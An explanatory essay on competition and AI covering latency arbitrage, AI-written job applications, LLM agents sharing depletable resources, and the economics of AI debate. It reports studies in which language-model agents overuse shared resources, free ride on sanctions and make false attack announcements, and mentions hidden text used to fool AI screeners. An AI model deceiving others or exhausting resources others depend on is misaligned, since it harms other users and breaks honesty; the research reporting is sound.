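The SEC approved IEX as a stock exchange in 2016. In 2020 it allowed IEX to apply its repricing technology to publicly displayed stock orders. Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-speed trader, challenged that decision, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2022. The SEC approved a similar exchange for options in September 2025, and Citadel sued again.

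An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a stock at a set price by a set date. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks but 1.5 million options, so a change in one stock's price can leave hundreds or thousands of option quotes out of date. Citadel disputed that latency arbitrage occurs in options and that IEX's method would target it accurately. It also argued that the new exchange would discriminate unfairly and burden competition. The court rejected these arguments in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported that IEX could open the exchange later in the year. In the ruling, Rosenbaum states as fact that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage, but that figure is a rough extrapolation from nine weeks of London stock trading.

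The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposes to rescind a rule that generally stops exchanges from trading a stock at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Brokers would have more freedom to avoid exchanges whose quotes they distrust, but exchanges could still process orders one at a time.

Continuous trading remains the norm, and Taiwan's stock exchange switched to it in 2020 from auctions held every few seconds. IEX handles only a little over 2.5% of US stock trading, according to Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange*. A firm that stops sniping on IEX still needs its fast equipment everywhere else, so one small exchange can protect its own market makers but can't end the spending on speed. The larger exchanges have little reason to follow IEX, because making speed worthless would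 mean giving up one of their own products. In a talk summarised by a16z crypto, Budish explained that exchanges now make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees.

### Competing with computing power

Traders can also compete by analysing data better, which takes computing power. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, models this as a contest for relative position. Each of *N* traders knows some profitable patterns that the others have not found, and chooses how fast to expand its computing power, *g*. If the average rate of expansion is *m*, the trader's payoff is

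*R*(*g* − *m*) − *c*(*g*) − *D*(*m*).

The first term is the gain from expanding faster than average, and the second is the cost of doing so. The third is the value a trader's existing patterns lose as everyone's computing power grows, because rivals with more of it find the same patterns sooner. In equilibrium all traders expand at the same rate, which satisfies

*R*′(0)(1 − 1/*N*) − *D*′(*g*)/*N* = *c*′(*g*).

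The left side is a trader's gain from expanding slightly faster. This expansion raises the average a little, which takes away 1/*N* of the relative gain. It also speeds up the loss of patterns, but the trader counts only 1/*N* of that effect.

For example, suppose *R*′(0) is 8, the cost is *g*²/2 and the loss of patterns is 4*m*. Two traders would each expand at a rate of 2, and four would each expand at a rate of 5. With four, each pays 12.5 for computing and loses 20 in patterns, and none gets ahead. Each would be 32.5 better off if nobody expanded. Adding rivals makes each trader worse off because every trader then bears a smaller share of the damage it does, and so expands faster.

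The conclusion holds only if the extra computing power just changes which traders are ahead. If it also uncovers patterns that would otherwise go unfound, some expansion is worth paying for. Noguer i Alonso suggests that machine learning has mostly raised spending, with computing and data suppliers earning more while traders' combined excess returns stayed roughly flat, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would not stop this contest, because that interval leaves plenty of time for computation.

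Noguer i Alonso expects the problem to be worse among AI trading agents that share the same underlying models and tools. Unless they learn to hold back from competing, they will tend to find the same patterns at the same time, and their trading will remove the profit almost at once. Before deploying an agent, a firm can check for this by testing how much of the agent's strategy an off-the-shelf model can recover from public data.

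## AI-written job applications against AI screening

The time an applicant spends on a letter may help an employer decide whom to hire. In a 1973 article on job markets, the economist Michael Spence explained the logic of signals that take time or money to send. Investors, by contrast, learn nothing useful about traders from the money traders spend on speed.

Suppose ten people apply for a job worth $50 in profit to whoever gets it. Five are strong and five are weak, but their profiles look the same. A letter tailored to the job costs a strong applicant $4 worth of time, because they quickly see what the job involves. An equally convincing letter would cost a weak applicant $12. The employer picks at random among those who send a tailored letter. If only the strong applicants write one, each has a one-in-five chance, worth $10, and expects to make $6 after the cost of the letter. A weak applicant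 who joined them would have a one-in-six chance, worth $8.33, which is less than the $12 cost. So the weak applicants don't write letters, and the employer always hires someone strong. The letters cost $20 in total, but they improve the outcome, unlike tickets in a lottery contest.

If AI halves the cost of writing a tailored letter, to $2 for strong applicants and $6 for weak ones, three of the weak applicants gain by writing too, and the employer hires a weak one three times in eight. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents for everyone, all ten write, and the employer hires a weak applicant half the time. Every applicant then expects to make $4.90, whereas before AI the strong ones expected $6 and the weak ones nothing. Total spending on letters falls from $20 to $1, but the employer learns nothing from them. No applicant can safely stop tailoring, because a generic letter would stand out among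 nine tailored ones.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short remote jobs. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who has used it.

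To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details and understood the goal, and four were about general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. The job-specific questions counted double, but a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The scaled total ran from 0 to 18.

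Before ChatGPT, the average tailoring score was 5.2. Scoring one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less, while the general quality of the proposal made no clear difference. Applicants who spent longer reading the post and writing the proposal produced more tailored ones, and when employers hired these applicants, they more often finished the job with a five-star rating. On average, applicants spent only about a minute and a half on the reading and writing.

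Proposals written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average. By the spring and summer of 2024, scoring one standard deviation higher was worth only as much as a $14.85 price cut, and the score no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose work when employers choose more on price. Among workers with both the highest ability and the highest costs, the chances of being hired fell the most, by 24%. Average pay fell by 5%, and workers as a whole were 4% worse off even though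 they no longer spent time writing proposals. Employers were better off by less than 1%, because lower prices made up for weaker hires.

The simulation is more extreme than what happened on the site, where employers still gave some weight to tailoring in 2024. It also infers each worker's ability from the price they asked and the time they spent applying, so the 19% and 14% figures depend on the model being right about why some workers spend longer applying than others.

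Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs from the months around the launch of the site's tool. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between letter and job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%. Employers gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation on the site when deciding whom to contact, which favours established workers over newcomers. Employers considering first-time job seekers have no such record to use. They found no change in pay or in the share of jobs filled or completed. This suggests that the damage was limited in the first five months, although the quality of the completed work could still have fallen.

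### How much of the flood comes from AI

Employers now process 291 applications for every hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to an analysis of 109 million applications in *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026). This is the most quoted figure on application volume, and it comes from Ashby, a company that sells recruiting software. About 7% to 8% of applications led to an interview in 2021, compared with 4.7% for business jobs and 3.6% for technical jobs now.

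Applications per hire can rise because people apply more or because companies hire less, and both have happened. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* puts hiring at 30% below its 2021 level, with recruiting teams 14% smaller and each recruiter handling 93% more applications. These figures imply that total applications rose by about 66% and applications per hire by a factor of about 2.4. The fall in hiring alone would have raised the ratio by 43%.

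AI also can't account for the whole 66%. People apply to more jobs when work is hard to find, and in Perry's data applications were already rising in 2022, before ChatGPT's release at the end of November. Applications per hire can also fall while AI use continues. *The Hire Standard* (2026), from Greenhouse, another software company, reports that applications stayed flat from January to August 2026 while hires rose by 27.7%, and applications per hire dropped from 249 to 199.

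On Freelancer.com, applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterward, although employers posted jobs at about the same rate and filled nearly the same share of them. A shortage of jobs therefore doesn't explain the increase. AI may not be the main cause either, because the number of workers applying grew by 46%, while applications per worker grew by only 23%. Cui and colleagues saw no large jump in applications when the site launched its tool, perhaps because the site limits how many each worker can send.

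Applying for jobs was getting easier long before language models. Bagga and Mann (2026), in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, found that among unemployed Americans who had applied for work in the previous four weeks, about 70% had sent three applications or fewer in 1979–80, and virtually none had sent more than ten. By 2021–22, almost 20% had sent at least 20. Bagga and Mann argue that online applications made companies choosier and slower to fill jobs, which lengthened unemployment for the workers they passed over. In their model, AI makes applying even easier but also makes applications less informative. The loss of information offsets about half the effect of easier applications, and on balance AI speeds up the existing trend.

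### What the applicants use up

Employers have limited time to read applications. Galdin and Silbert estimate that an employer on Freelancer.com considered about 12 of the 29 applications for an average job before ChatGPT, and about 17 of the 63 after it. Each extra application makes the employer less likely to read the others, and its sender has no reason to take that into account. Horton and Vasserman, in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, add that applicants ignore what the employer would gain from a good match, so a job can attract too few applications as well as too many.

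The credibility of written applications is closer to a commons than an employer's attention is. Nobody owns that credibility, and every AI-written letter weakens it a little. Cui and colleagues found that the increase in employer replies from tailoring a letter fell by 70% for letters written with the site's tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but people who wrote their own also lost out because employers couldn't reliably tell the difference. An employer can get its reading time back by closing a job to new applicants, but it can't make letters trustworthy again on its own.

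Employers also use up applicants' trust. Greenhouse's internal data, reported in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026), indicate that companies are not actively trying to fill 18% to 22% of the jobs they post. Applicants who suspect that a job isn't real, or that no human will read their cover letters, have little reason to write them carefully. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls the cycle an "AI doom loop" in Paoli (2025), *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters*.

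### Screening, tests, limits and fees

AI screening saves reading time, but it can't recover information that the letters no longer contain. In the example with ten applicants, a program that ranks ten equally good letters in a second still picks a weak applicant half the time. Applicants can also exploit the screening software in new ways. In a Greenhouse survey that Paoli reports, 41% of US job seekers admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters. Only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people, according to Axios. Software can do better with evidence that is harder to fake. In Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that software could point employers to workers who have completed many similar jobs.

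Live tests and interviews restore the difference in effort that made letters informative. A strong programmer can fix a bug while the employer watches, and a weak one may not manage it. But watching takes staff time, and in Perry's data, interviewing for one technical hire took 23.3 hours of it in early 2026, up from 18 in 2021. Remote interviews are also open to cheating, and 65% of US hiring managers in the Greenhouse survey had caught applicants using AI deceptively, for example by reading out generated answers or appearing as a deepfake. An AI interviewer saves staff time but may drive away good candidates, since 38% of US applicants say they have abandoned an application because of one. Galdin also suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest, which costs money but lets the employer see real work.

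Limits on applications save employers' attention with little harm to hiring. *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) tested a soft cap on an online job site. Jobs stopped accepting applications after a set number unless the employer clicked a button to allow more. The cap cut applications by 11%, with no discernible effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match. A milder measure is to show job seekers how many people have already applied. *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026) found that this steers people towards less crowded jobs but also increases the total number of applications.

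Limiting how many applications each person can send can also restore some information. Freelancer.com allows free members six a month, and someone with only six is unlikely to waste one on a job they don't want. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* distinguishes such signals of interest from signals of quality. The limit does little to reveal quality, because strong and weak applicants can send the same number. Applicants can also get around it cheaply, since $4.99 a month raises the limit to 50 and $8.95 raises it to 100.

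A flat fee has the same weakness on its own. When AI writes all ten letters in the example, everyone expects about $5 from applying, so a $2 fee deters nobody and a $6 fee deters strong and weak applicants alike. A fee works better alongside a test that weak applicants usually fail. If a weak applicant's chance drops to 2%, applying is worth only $1 to them, and the $2 fee keeps them away. A strong applicant with a 20% chance still expects $10. But a fee can exclude good applicants who are short of money, and unlike a tailored letter, it doesn't show that the applicant has read the job description.

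### The case for AI help

Judging applicants by their letters also kept out capable people who wrote poor ones. Cui and colleagues found that the site's tool most improved the letters of workers who had previously tailored theirs least. They also cite an earlier study by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton, in which software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar improved job seekers' chances of getting hired without making employers less satisfied. Such corrections can remove a distraction and still leave evidence that the applicant has read the job post, which is lost when software generates the whole letter.

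Trials with language models are less encouraging. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not get them more interviews. The improvements were in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. Access to the AI tool on Freelancer.com raised a worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, but Cui and colleagues consider this result only suggestive. Even if the advantage is real, it could disappear once everyone has access.

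Some signs also suggest that employers are coping. Axios reports that 49% of hiring managers think AI has improved the quality of candidates, although this is only their opinion. In Perry's data, hires per recruiter have recovered from 4.5 a quarter in early 2023 to 7.3. Perry also finds that people who reach an interview are more likely to get an offer than in 2021, and takes this to mean that companies are choosing better. This is hard to reconcile with Perry's finding that companies interview about 18 people per technical hire, up from about 12.

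AI-assisted letters may still carry some information if applicants edit them. On Freelancer.com, more than three-quarters of these letters were sent within a minute of the worker clicking the button to generate a draft. When workers spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, their chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average chance was 0.44%. But workers may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them, so the editing itself may not have raised their chances.

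Galdin and Silbert expect AI to be more useful where applicants have less reason to oversell themselves. In a market with plenty of jobs, workers could use it to explain what kind of work they want, which would help employers find a good match. But when 63 people apply for one job, each has a reason to use AI to look like the best candidate.

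## AI agents sharing a resource that can run out

Overfishing a lake in one month reduces what everyone can catch in the next. Economists call a commons that can grow back, like a fish stock, renewable. Applicants also use up an employer's reading time, but the employer has more of it the next day however much they used. AI agents that manage a shared battery or reservoir would face the same problem as the people fishing, since taking too much now would leave less for later.

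### A lake shared by five agents

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, describe a fishery simple enough to work through by hand. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch as much as they choose, and whatever is left doubles, up to the 100 tons that the lake can support. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, and this can go on for ever. If each tries to take 12, the lake is empty in the third month:

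| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

By then each agent has caught 32 tons, less than it would have caught in four months of taking 10.

A much smaller excess can also empty the lake. Suppose one agent takes 12 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each, and all five take 10 each every month after that. The lake starts the second month with 96 tons and the next four months with 92, 84, 68 and 36, and the agents empty it in the sixth month. The safe catch is half of what the lake holds. With 96 tons in the lake, a catch of 48 keeps the stock steady, and a catch of 46 restores it to 100.

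One reason agents overfish is that their interests conflict. A ton of fish left in the lake becomes two tons by the next month, but the agent that leaves it can expect to catch only a fifth of that, or 0.4 tons. An agent that looks only one month ahead therefore gains 0.6 tons by taking the fish now, while the other four lose 1.6 tons between them. An agent that looks further ahead may still hold back, because it can't catch anything once the lake is empty.

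Agents that try to keep the lake from running out can still misjudge how much they can catch, for example by assuming that 50 tons is safe after the stock has fallen to 96. They can also fail to coordinate, as when all five work out that the group has to catch 4 tons less this month but each leaves the cut to the others.

Quotas and fines can settle a conflict of interest between agents fishing the same lake, but they don't help if whoever sets them has also misjudged how much fishing the lake can sustain. A correct forecast helps agents that want the fish to last, but it gives a selfish, impatient agent no reason to catch less. Agents that only fail to coordinate may just need a way to decide how much each one catches.

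### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's evidence

In a 1968 essay, "The Tragedy of the Commons", the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gets the full value of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage from its grazing. The economist H. Scott Gordon had made a similar argument about fisheries in 1954. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Draining the Energy Commons* that Gordon's model implies boats with free access to a fishery compete away the surplus it could have yielded. In Posner's account of rent-seeking, new contestants use up a prize in much the same way.

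The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises her 1990 findings that such resources are rarely open to everyone and that communities have kept many irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests going for centuries. The lasting arrangements tended to have clear rules about who may use the resource, people who monitor its use, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. For large resources, local groups often worked within larger ones.

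Hardin's argument holds for a pasture that anyone can enter and nobody manages. Ostrom's cases show that users can often change those conditions themselves, without a private owner or a central government. But the users she studied were neighbours who knew one another and expected to keep meeting, and AI agents may do neither.

### Early experiments

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. The agents collected apples on a grid. Apples grew back faster where more of them remained nearby. If the agents picked a patch clean, no apples grew back there for the rest of the game.

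At first the agents moved at random and left plenty of apples. After about 900 games, they harvested so well that they stripped the grid halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had by moving at random. An agent training alone learned to harvest sustainably, so the regrowth rule was not too hard to learn. The damage came mainly from conflicting interests, since another agent could take any apple that one agent left.

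The harvest recovered after the agents learned to use a beam that removed a rival from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents picking, the apples had time to grow back. When only one agent in twelve had the beam, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more than they did. Inequality was greater on maps where walls made it easier to keep rivals out. The beam excluded rivals rather than fining them for taking too much, and the agents had not agreed to hold back.

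Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in GovSim, which includes the five-agent fishery and two similar resources, a pasture and a river. The agents privately chose how much to take, saw what the others had taken, and then talked. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined the group, GPT-4o's rate fell to 33.3%.

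Agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not communicate. When they could, they settled on a limit at or below the safe one in most conversations, and only about 1% of what they said concerned excuses or punishment. Most of the overuse seems to have come from misjudging how much they could safely take, since even models choosing a catch alone picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

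Piatti and colleagues also added a reminder based on the question "What if everybody does that?", and the resource lasted four months longer on average. They attribute this to moral reasoning, but the reminder also included the exact amount the agents could take before the stock would shrink, so it may have worked simply because they didn't have to calculate that amount themselves.

### A reserve that patient agents could have kept

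Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave four copies of the same language model a shared energy reserve. Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and could cover all but 2.75 kWh from its own daytime surplus, so the group was 11 kWh short every night. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest. If it was empty, it did not refill by itself.

Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate or see how much the others took. They could save energy by switching off some of their demand, and they bought power from the grid if the reserve ran short. The experiment had 180 runs of 24 rounds each, using small models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families.

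When the reserve could replace 11 kWh or more per round, the agents kept it in good condition. In the harshest setting it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, and the agents emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs with low reasoning effort. If each agent had saved a little under half a kilowatt-hour per night, the reserve would have held steady at the start. Instead, the agents met their needs early on and made more than 93% of their grid purchases in the second half of the run.

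To find out whether the language models could have avoided this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what a planner in charge of all four agents would do. The planner kept the reserve healthy. Four agents that each looked after only their own supply also kept it healthy, as long as they valued service in the next round at least 94% as much as service now. When they valued it only 90% as much, they drained the reserve about as badly as the language models had.

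Conflicting interests alone therefore can't explain the depletion, since patient selfish agents would have avoided it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call it a coordination failure, but they acknowledge that poor planning or a partial understanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10%, which suggests that Gemini had partly misjudged the problem. The extra effort made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

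### Large groups of selfish assistants

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the conflict of interest more clearly. The researchers had three language models write strategies for a resource game, half with instructions to be selfish and half with instructions to serve the group. The models turned their strategies into computer code, so simulating 512 users took little compute. In each round an agent could take a normal share or a double share. Users then tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more.

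In groups of four, the population ended up with 91% of the best possible total welfare, on a scale where 0% is the worst possible. In groups of 64, it ended up with 15%, and only 19% of users still had assistants with instructions to serve the group. One reason is that, under the game's regrowth formula, an agent that takes a double share from a full resource leaves the next round's stock 16% smaller in a group of four but less than 1% smaller in a group of 64. The agent doubles its immediate take in both cases. Small groups also help because some happen to contain only cooperative assistants, which then do well enough that others copy them.

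Even groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's cooperative strategies reached only about 50% of the possible welfare, so telling every assistant to care about the group would not have been enough. The result of the copying process depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners, although large groups remained riskier.

### Crowding a resource that comes back at once

A charging station with two sockets is overloaded when seven cars arrive together, but its full capacity returns in the next hour. The difficulty is getting the right number of cars to turn up. Johnson (2026) studied this kind of problem in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, using seven small language models and a capacity of one to six. In each round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back, knowing only how many agents had tried in recent rounds.

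In the simplest population, each agent tried to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With seven agents and a capacity of two, this overloads the resource in about 32% of rounds. The more sophisticated populations mixed different models and let each agent adjust its behaviour after a success or failure. They overloaded the resource more often than the random agents when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less often when it was above.

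The learning agents tended to split into blocs that acted alike, typically two blocs of three and one agent on its own. Three agents arriving together overload a resource with two places, but not one with four. A rota would have prevented this coordination failure. The comparison also favours the random agents, because Johnson built the right probability into them, while the learning agents never learned the capacity or the size of the group.

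"More sophisticated" in this experiment means more varied and able to learn, not larger. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), larger commercial models played a similar game. They often did worse than coin flips, and the more capable models caused more overloads.

Crowding can also leave capacity unused. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents each chose between a server that could finish six jobs and another that could finish two. All nine saw a record of a successful request at the larger server, which had just recovered from a failure. With four of the five models, nearly every agent chose that server, so the group finished about six jobs instead of eight. Any one agent would have done better by switching, because its job was certain to succeed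 on the idle server but had only a two-in-three chance on the crowded one.

Telling two of the models that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 6 jobs to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, the average fell to 5.12. Different numbers helped only because they gave identical agents a reason to act differently. They made no clear difference to Claude Haiku 5.5, which kept choosing the same server.

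### False beliefs about the resource

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty GPT-5 mini agents used up a shared environment by building industry and armies. The experimenters deliberately misinformed the agents, telling them in the prompts that green production could restore the environment when it could only slow the loss. The design combined this induced misjudgement with a real conflict of interest, because agents could attack one another and seize industry. Every agent received the false claim, so the experiment can't show how much of the depletion the claim caused.

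The agents' own false statements were about attacks. Some versions of the game let them announce whom they would attack next, and 44% of the announcements did not match what they did. The rate rose to 65% when the prompt allowed lying. In most mismatches, the agent threatened an attack and then attacked no one or chose a different target. At most about 2% of announcements promised peace and were followed by an attack. Some mismatches may have been changes of plan, since the agents acted a turn after the announcement.

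Although the announcements were unreliable, agents exhausted the environment in only 7% of runs with them, compared with 40% without. But the share of agents still alive at the end was also lower with announcements, at 35% rather than 65%, so the environment may have lasted because fewer agents were left to use it.

Bhandary and colleagues also told some agents how much of the environment was left. In their summary they credit this with reducing depletion, but their detailed results suggest the opposite. When the initial stock was large, informed agents preserved 57% of it and uninformed agents 73%. When it was small, both groups exhausted it in every run. Accurate information can thus make agents less cautious while they still have a reason to compete.

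### Quotas, prices and sanctions

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), a shared pool of money lasted much longer when the most powerful agent's take was limited. Four agents shared a pool of $120 that doubled after each round, up to its original size. When all four had equal power, the pool lasted an average of 11.5 of the 12 rounds across six models. When one agent moved last and could take everything the others had left, the pool lasted an average of 4.5 rounds. Limiting that agent to $30, the same as the others, raised the average to 8.2.

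The $30 limit was loose, because four agents taking $30 each would still empty the pool in one round. A sustainable limit would have been $15 each. With GPT-5, the $30 limit still made the pool last all 12 rounds in every run, compared with an average of 3.8 rounds without it.

Agents can also write their own limits. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used the same lake of 100 tons and five agents, each needing 7 tons a month to survive. The agents proposed laws as short computer programs, tested them and voted on them. Groups that could make laws lasted 12 months without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that could not. Rehm made enough comparisons that this improvement could be due to chance.

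Laws helped little once the lake could no longer feed everyone. After its capacity shrank to 56 tons, the safe catch was 28 tons, enough for four agents but not five. Only 2.5% of the groups with laws then survived without starvation, and no group without laws did. Agents often proposed laws to exile a named member but passed only 1.6% of them. In a separate test, they approved an exile law in 8% of votes when it named the victim immediately and in 55% when the removal would happen later.

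A shared fund of 100 tons, enough to cover the monthly shortfall of 7 tons for more than a year, raised the survival rate to 27.5%. All five agents lived in ten of the eleven successful runs. A quota can divide a shortage or prevent one, but it could not feed all five agents here because the lake supports only four.

None of these experiments tested charging agents for each unit they take. In the original fishery, a charge worth more than 0.6 tons of fish per ton caught would remove the one-month gain from overfishing. A charge worth 1.6 tons would cover all the harm an agent does to the others in the next month. Whoever sets the charge has to know how fast the fish grow back, so misjudgement would still be a problem.

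The evidence on sanctions is discouraging. In experiments with people who pay into a common fund, the option of paying to punish others raises final contributions by about 12 tokens. Teo found no such gain with language models of any size. The models often punished the wrong participants, and did so from the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate against. In a similar game, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without, and models trained to reason at length tended to free ride. An agent that punishes gives up something itself while everyone shares the benefit, so each agent has a reason to leave the punishing to others. Rival sellers can punish each other more easily, because a price cut that hurts a competitor can also win customers.

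### From simulations to deployed agents

These experiments show that agents can ruin a shared resource even when each follows reasonable instructions, but the measured percentages are not forecasts. Most of the experiments used small groups, copies of one model, and a resource with a simple regrowth rule. Many of the models were small or are now out of date, although Ezaki and colleagues found crowding in recent ones.

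The results also depend on wording. In Rehm's voting test, a single added sentence could move agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Ezaki and colleagues found that, when Claude Haiku 5.5 agents knew a server could recover, a more detailed layout of the same server report raised the share trying a recovered server from 1% to 99%. A company whose prompts differ from the experimenters' could see much better or worse behaviour.

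Deployed agents also tend to use resources that somebody owns. A cloud provider can measure each customer's use, charge for it and cut off anyone who exceeds a limit. The agents sharing the energy reserve could not do this to one another. Sites on the open web have less protection than a cloud provider. Willis and colleagues cite AI crawlers that took small code-hosting sites offline while competing to download training data. The crawlers' operators had little reason to hold back, because the overload harmed the sites rather than them.

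*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends controls much like Ostrom's, including monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions. But an agent that keeps no memory between sessions won't learn from a warning, and its operator may not read it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, therefore combines sanctions with technical limits on how often an agent can act. These limits work even if the agent has no record of its last penalty, provided the operator can't avoid them by opening another account.

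## AI debate in theory: why opposition might bring out the truth

Courts expect to learn something from two lawyers arguing for opposite verdicts, even if neither lawyer cares about the truth. AI safety researchers hope to use AI models in a similar way, by having two of them argue before a human judge who could not work out the answer alone. How much the judge learns depends on what each side can hide or invent, and on how well the judge reasons. Economists studied these conditions long before anyone proposed AI debate.

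### The economics of advocacy

Suppose a landlord has a survey that grades the damp in a flat from 1 (dry) to 5 (soaked). The landlord can show the survey or keep quiet, but can't forge it. A sceptical tenant assumes that silence means a 5. Landlords with any grade from 1 to 4 then do better to show the survey, so the tenant learns the grade without hearing from anyone else. A trusting tenant assumes that silence means an average flat, so landlords with a 4 or a 5 keep quiet. That tenant needs another source, such as a former tenant who has a copy of the survey and holds a grudge against the landlord.

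In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition between informed parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker knows the subject and understands what the parties want. A less sophisticated decision-maker gains from competition if the parties' interests are opposed enough, but competition alone doesn't guarantee full disclosure. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the decision-maker to know it. If a flat is damp, two letting agents competing for the same commission don't meet this condition, because neither wants the tenant to know.

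Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole asked who has a reason to look for it. Suppose a city can close a road to cars, widen it or leave it alone. Searching for a good reason to close it takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, and the same is true of searching for a good reason to widen it. If both searches succeed, or neither does, the city leaves the road alone. The city can't prove how hard an investigator worked or what the evidence showed, so it has to tie payment to the decision, as Beniers, Dur and Swank explain in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003).

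If a single investigator earns a reward for any change to the road, searching for one reason gives a 40% chance of earning it, and searching for both gives only 48%, because the road stays as it is if both searches succeed and the reasons cancel out. The second search is therefore worth $1,000 of effort only if the reward is at least $12,500, and the city then pays $6,000 on average. Two advocates are cheaper. One earns a reward only if the city closes the road, and the other only if the city widens it. Each wins 24% of the time by searching and never wins otherwise, so a reward of about $4,170 is enough. The city then pays $2,000 on average, which is the cost of the two searches. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no reward will persuade a single investigator to do both.

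The advocates in this example can't forge or hide evidence, and the city weighs it correctly. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a trial in which each side can withhold evidence but not forge it. Cross-examination exposes some dishonest witnesses but makes some honest ones look dishonest. If the witness's own lawyer can't ask questions afterwards, cross-examination only shifts the court's mistakes from one side to the other, and both sides have less reason to gather evidence. Allowing those questions reduces the mistakes, although the cross-examined side still has less reason to gather evidence.

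Gordon Tullock, who devised the lottery contest, thought that adversarial trials waste much of the effort put into them, because one side is usually in the wrong and spends its money misleading the court. An investigating judge, as in much of continental Europe, spends money finding out what happened. *Common law versus civil law* (2008), a blog post about Tullock's argument, adds that such a judge can drop a hopeless line of inquiry before the lawyers have spent much on it. Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* places the two systems at opposite ends of a scale, where the best mix depends on how the value of correct verdicts compares with the cost of reaching them.

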